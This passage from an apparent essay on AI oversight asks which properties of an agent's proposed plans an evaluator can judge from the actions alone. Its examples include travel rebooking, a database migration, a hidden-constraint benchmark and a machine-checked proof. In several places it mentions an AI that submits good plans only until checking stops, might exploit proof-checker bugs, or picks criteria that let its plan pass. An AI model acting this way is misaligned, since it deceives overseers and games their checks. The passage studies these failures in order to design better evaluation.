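The condition is also stricter than many designers need. With the payoffs used earlier, an evaluator does better to approve every plan in a cell where 99% are sound than to check them.

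Mahran's theory allows g to be any function, even one that would take centuries to compute, so the test needs its second condition. Two partly filled Sudoku grids may look completely different, but the evaluator may not be able to work out in time which of them has a solution.

### Sorting the properties

The table applies the test to properties an evaluator might care about. "Actions alone" means the task, the proposed actions and any rules or model of the situation the evaluator already has.

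| Property | What the evaluator can judge it from | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps can run in order | Actions alone, in a known model | Simulating the steps settles it | Step 5 reads from a table that step 1 creates |
| The plan meets its budget and deadline | Actions alone | The evaluator can add up known costs and times | A 14-day wait breaks a 10-day deadline |
| It avoids forbidden actions | Actions alone | A forbidden action has to appear in the plan | The plan emails customer records to an outside address |
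| It requests only suitable permissions | Actions alone | The request names the permissions | A plan to move phone numbers asks for access to payroll |
| Someone could undo it | Actions alone, if their effects are known | The effects show whether a later action could reverse them | An airline can release a held fare, but a deleted column is lost without a copy |
| It follows a required breakdown | Actions and the breakdown | Matching actions to tasks can take too long | Two teams' checklists run side by side |
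| It suits the facts | Actions and a list of assumptions | The same actions can succeed or fail | Another program may read the old column |
| No cheaper plan exists | Actions and a certificate | Ruling out every other plan can take too long | Turning on 20 lights takes at least 20 presses |
| Why a step is there | Not from actions | Different purposes can lead to the same step | A wait may guard against errors or fit around staff holidays |
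| Whether the evidence is good | Not from actions | Strong and weak evidence can lead to the same steps | The proposer read one month of logs, or 12 |
| Which alternatives the proposer rejected | Not from actions | Rejected options leave no steps behind | A trial run ruled out a simpler plan |
| Provenance (where the material came from) | Not from actions | Approved and banned sources can supply the same material | A fare comes from a live listing or an old one |
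| What the proposer intends | Not from actions | Honest and dishonest proposers can submit the same plan | A proposer submits good plans only until people stop checking |

An evaluator can judge the five properties from actions alone only if someone has settled the rules beforehand. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls a task closed when the conditions for a valid action are already specified, and open when the system has to resolve them during the task. An evaluator can check a plan for a closed task against those conditions, but for an open task may first have to find out what counts as success, which evidence is acceptable, or who can approve the result.

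The main example is an AI agent that rebooks a business trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, and the fare rises by less than a set limit. An evaluator who knows the old booking can check all three conditions from the new one. The agent must also use the current travel policy and seat availability data less than 15 minutes old. An agent that relied on last year's policy might choose exactly the same flight, so an evaluator can't tell from the booking whether the agent followed this rule.

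An action can also be described too vaguely to judge. Armesto and Kolb point out that "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval to send it. They therefore describe an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. These details let an evaluator distinguish plans that would otherwise look the same, without revealing the proposer's reasons.

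Blind judgment also depends on how much of the plan the evaluator sees at once. An organisation may allow an employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. An evaluator who reads the whole plan can spot a breach of this rule from the actions alone. One who sees a single step at a time, with no memory of the others, will approve both steps.

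Reversibility is especially useful because it can determine how much else the evaluator needs to know. Armesto and Kolb suggest requiring more confidence for more serious actions. Suppose holding a fare requires 80% confidence and buying the ticket requires 95%. An evaluator that is 90% sure a rebooking meets every condition might let the agent hold the fare but ask for the evidence before the agent buys the ticket.

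### A permitted action that does harm

Deleting an old file is usually allowed, so a list of forbidden actions won't stop an agent from deleting the only copy of something important. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 simulated tasks built around constraints that users expect an agent to respect but don't mention. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose current projects or files without a backup. A user who asks it to forward an email thread to a new supplier doesn't want the supplier to read internal comments about pricing.

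These tasks fail the test for blind assessment, because the request and the action look identical whether or not the file has a backup.

But an evaluator can often check the actions once someone has put the constraint into words. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote each hidden constraint as a condition that an AI evaluator could mark as met or not. In the deletion task, the agent had to query the backup service before deleting any file, and the order of its actions shows whether it did. Writing such conditions required knowing the context. Two experts reviewed each task, and the researchers kept it only if everyone agreed that ordinary users would share its unstated expectations.

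The best of the 16 models tested met every condition in 48.3% of the tasks. Those models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the researchers discarded any task that all the leading models they tried could pass. The figure therefore doesn't show how often today's proposers miss constraints of this kind.

A proposer can use the same approach to make its own plan easier to judge. Suppose the backup plan began with the instruction "restore the new backup on a spare machine, compare it with the live data, and stop if anything is missing". The plan would then leave a tested backup in both case 1 and case 2, so the evaluator wouldn't need to know which case applied. Because the record is hidden, the extra step may repeat a test that someone ran last night. The approach also works only for assumptions that someone has thought of and that the executor can test in time, which rules out, for example,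 the assumption that a supplier will still be in business next year.

### An odd step that is necessary

An evaluator with a good model of the situation can find out whether a strange step is needed, without reading an explanation, by removing the step and simulating the rest of the plan. In the migration plan, step 2 has the shop's software write new phone numbers to both tables. If the model includes orders that arrive during the copying, removing step 2 leaves their phone numbers out of the new table, so the comparison in step 4 finds a difference and stops the plan.

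The 14-day wait in step 6 gives a different result. The simulated migration still succeeds without it, because the evaluator's model leaves out the faults that the wait guards against, which might appear after the switch. An evaluator that rejected plans for containing unnecessary steps would penalise this one for its safeguard. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that the robot may topple over could think it has no need to tuck in its arm before moving.

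An evaluator who knows enough about the plan and the world can work out whether a step is needed, but that doesn't show why the proposer included it. Even if the evaluator finds a good reason for the 14-day wait, the proposer may have copied the number from another project. The proposer's actual reason doesn't matter if 14 days is long enough, unless someone has to shorten the wait and wants to know what would be lost.

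### Proofs that nobody has to explain

Machine-checked mathematics suits blind review about as well as any subject could. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library.

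On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no paper to explain it. A written version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

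The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their grounds, which follow four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile?
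3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

The proof meets both conditions for blind assessment. Its validity depends only on the code and the rules of logic, so two identical files can't differ in validity. The check was also practical, since one independent program accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

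It helped that Alpöge hadn't written the statement his proof had to match. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, and experts had vetted that statement. Two separate tools confirmed that the new code proved exactly Mathlib's version.

The certifiers also needed checking software they could trust. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. As a precaution, the community ran several checkers written in different programming languages, hoping they wouldn't share a bug. Two of them came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false theorem.

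The certifiers could do without Alpöge's explanation because they had every logical step of the argument in a form that software could check. Few plans come with their full working in such a form, and an evaluator who has only the seven steps of the migration plan is closer to someone who is given the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is true" and nothing else.

Even in mathematics, the software can't check whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Buzzard set out the four questions, gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

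A valid proof of the wrong statement is harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

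For some theorems, just reading the statement is a large task. In Buzzard's example, the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. An evaluator of plans has the same difficulty when the goal is long or vague, and seeing the proposer's reasons makes little difference.

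### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians were still curious about the proof after it was certified. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. On 1 December, hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

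STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now assesses papers and their authors' understanding separately. Each submission to its 2027 meeting needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area, and that the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

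An author's understanding is one property that reviewers can't judge blind. Someone who spent years on a theorem and someone who prompted an AI for an afternoon could submit identical papers, so reviewers need something besides the paper to tell the two authors apart.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the paper to contain every claim and proof that reviewers need, and tell authors not to use the video to add claims, correct errors or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so a correct paper can be rejected because nobody can explain it. A confident talk might also make some reviewers more lenient, as explanations did with AI judges, although STOC doesn't judge production quality.

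Whether an evaluator needs this kind of understanding depends on what happens after approval. If the executor will carry out the plan once, exactly as written, correctness may be enough. But if people will have to adapt the plan when something changes, they are in the position of the students who inherited a software design, and they may be unable to revise the plan even if it is correct.

### What a minimal disclosure would contain

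Mahran's result about added observers suggests how to choose what to disclose. An item is worth including if it lets the evaluator tell apart cases that differ in the property under review, or if it makes a resource-intensive check feasible. In the backup example, the test record meets the first standard, but the name of the engineer who ran the test usually doesn't.

When the evaluator can judge a property from the actions alone, the proposer doesn't need to give its reasons. It should describe each action fully, including who carries it out and with what tool. The budget, the list of forbidden actions and the model of the situation should come from the user or the organisation, because a proposer that supplied these itself could choose ones that let its plan pass.

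For a required breakdown, labeling each action with the task it belongs to is usually enough. Each listed assumption should come with the step that depends on it and a place to check it, so the evaluator doesn't have to search. To check a claim that no cheaper plan exists, the evaluator needs only the certificate, not the history of the search that produced it.

The properties that actions don't reveal need more care, because the proposer's account may be the only source. The proposer should state where its evidence came from, when it obtained the evidence and what period the evidence covers, and should link to a record that it can't edit. Disclosing the strongest rejected alternative and the result that ruled it out is often enough. To explain a step's purpose, the proposer can name the condition that the step creates or the failure it guards against.

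Armesto and Kolb propose recording information like this in a form with fixed fields, so that anything unresolved shows up as a gap. A minimal disclosure for the migration plan might look like this:

```
Tasks
  Steps 1-4   fill the contacts table
  Steps 5-6   move the software over to it
  Step 7      clear up

Assumption behind step 7
  Claim       only the shop's software reads the old column
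  Check       database access log, past 30 days

Purpose of step 6
  Guards      against faults that appear after the switch
  Covers      anything that runs at least every 14 days

Rejected alternative
  Plan        close the shop and copy everything at once
  Check       log of the trial run, 3 hours
```

An evaluator could read this in under a minute and see that both periods are too short to include a quarterly report. It omits general arguments for approving the plan.

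The form has no field for intent, because a dishonest proposer would fill it in the same way as an honest one. Mahran observes that any behaviour could come from an agent with nothing to hide, so behaviour is evidence of concealment only if the evaluator already knows what honest agents do. An evaluator that needs to know the proposer's intent has to use sources the proposer doesn't control, such as system logs or measurements of the model's internal activity.
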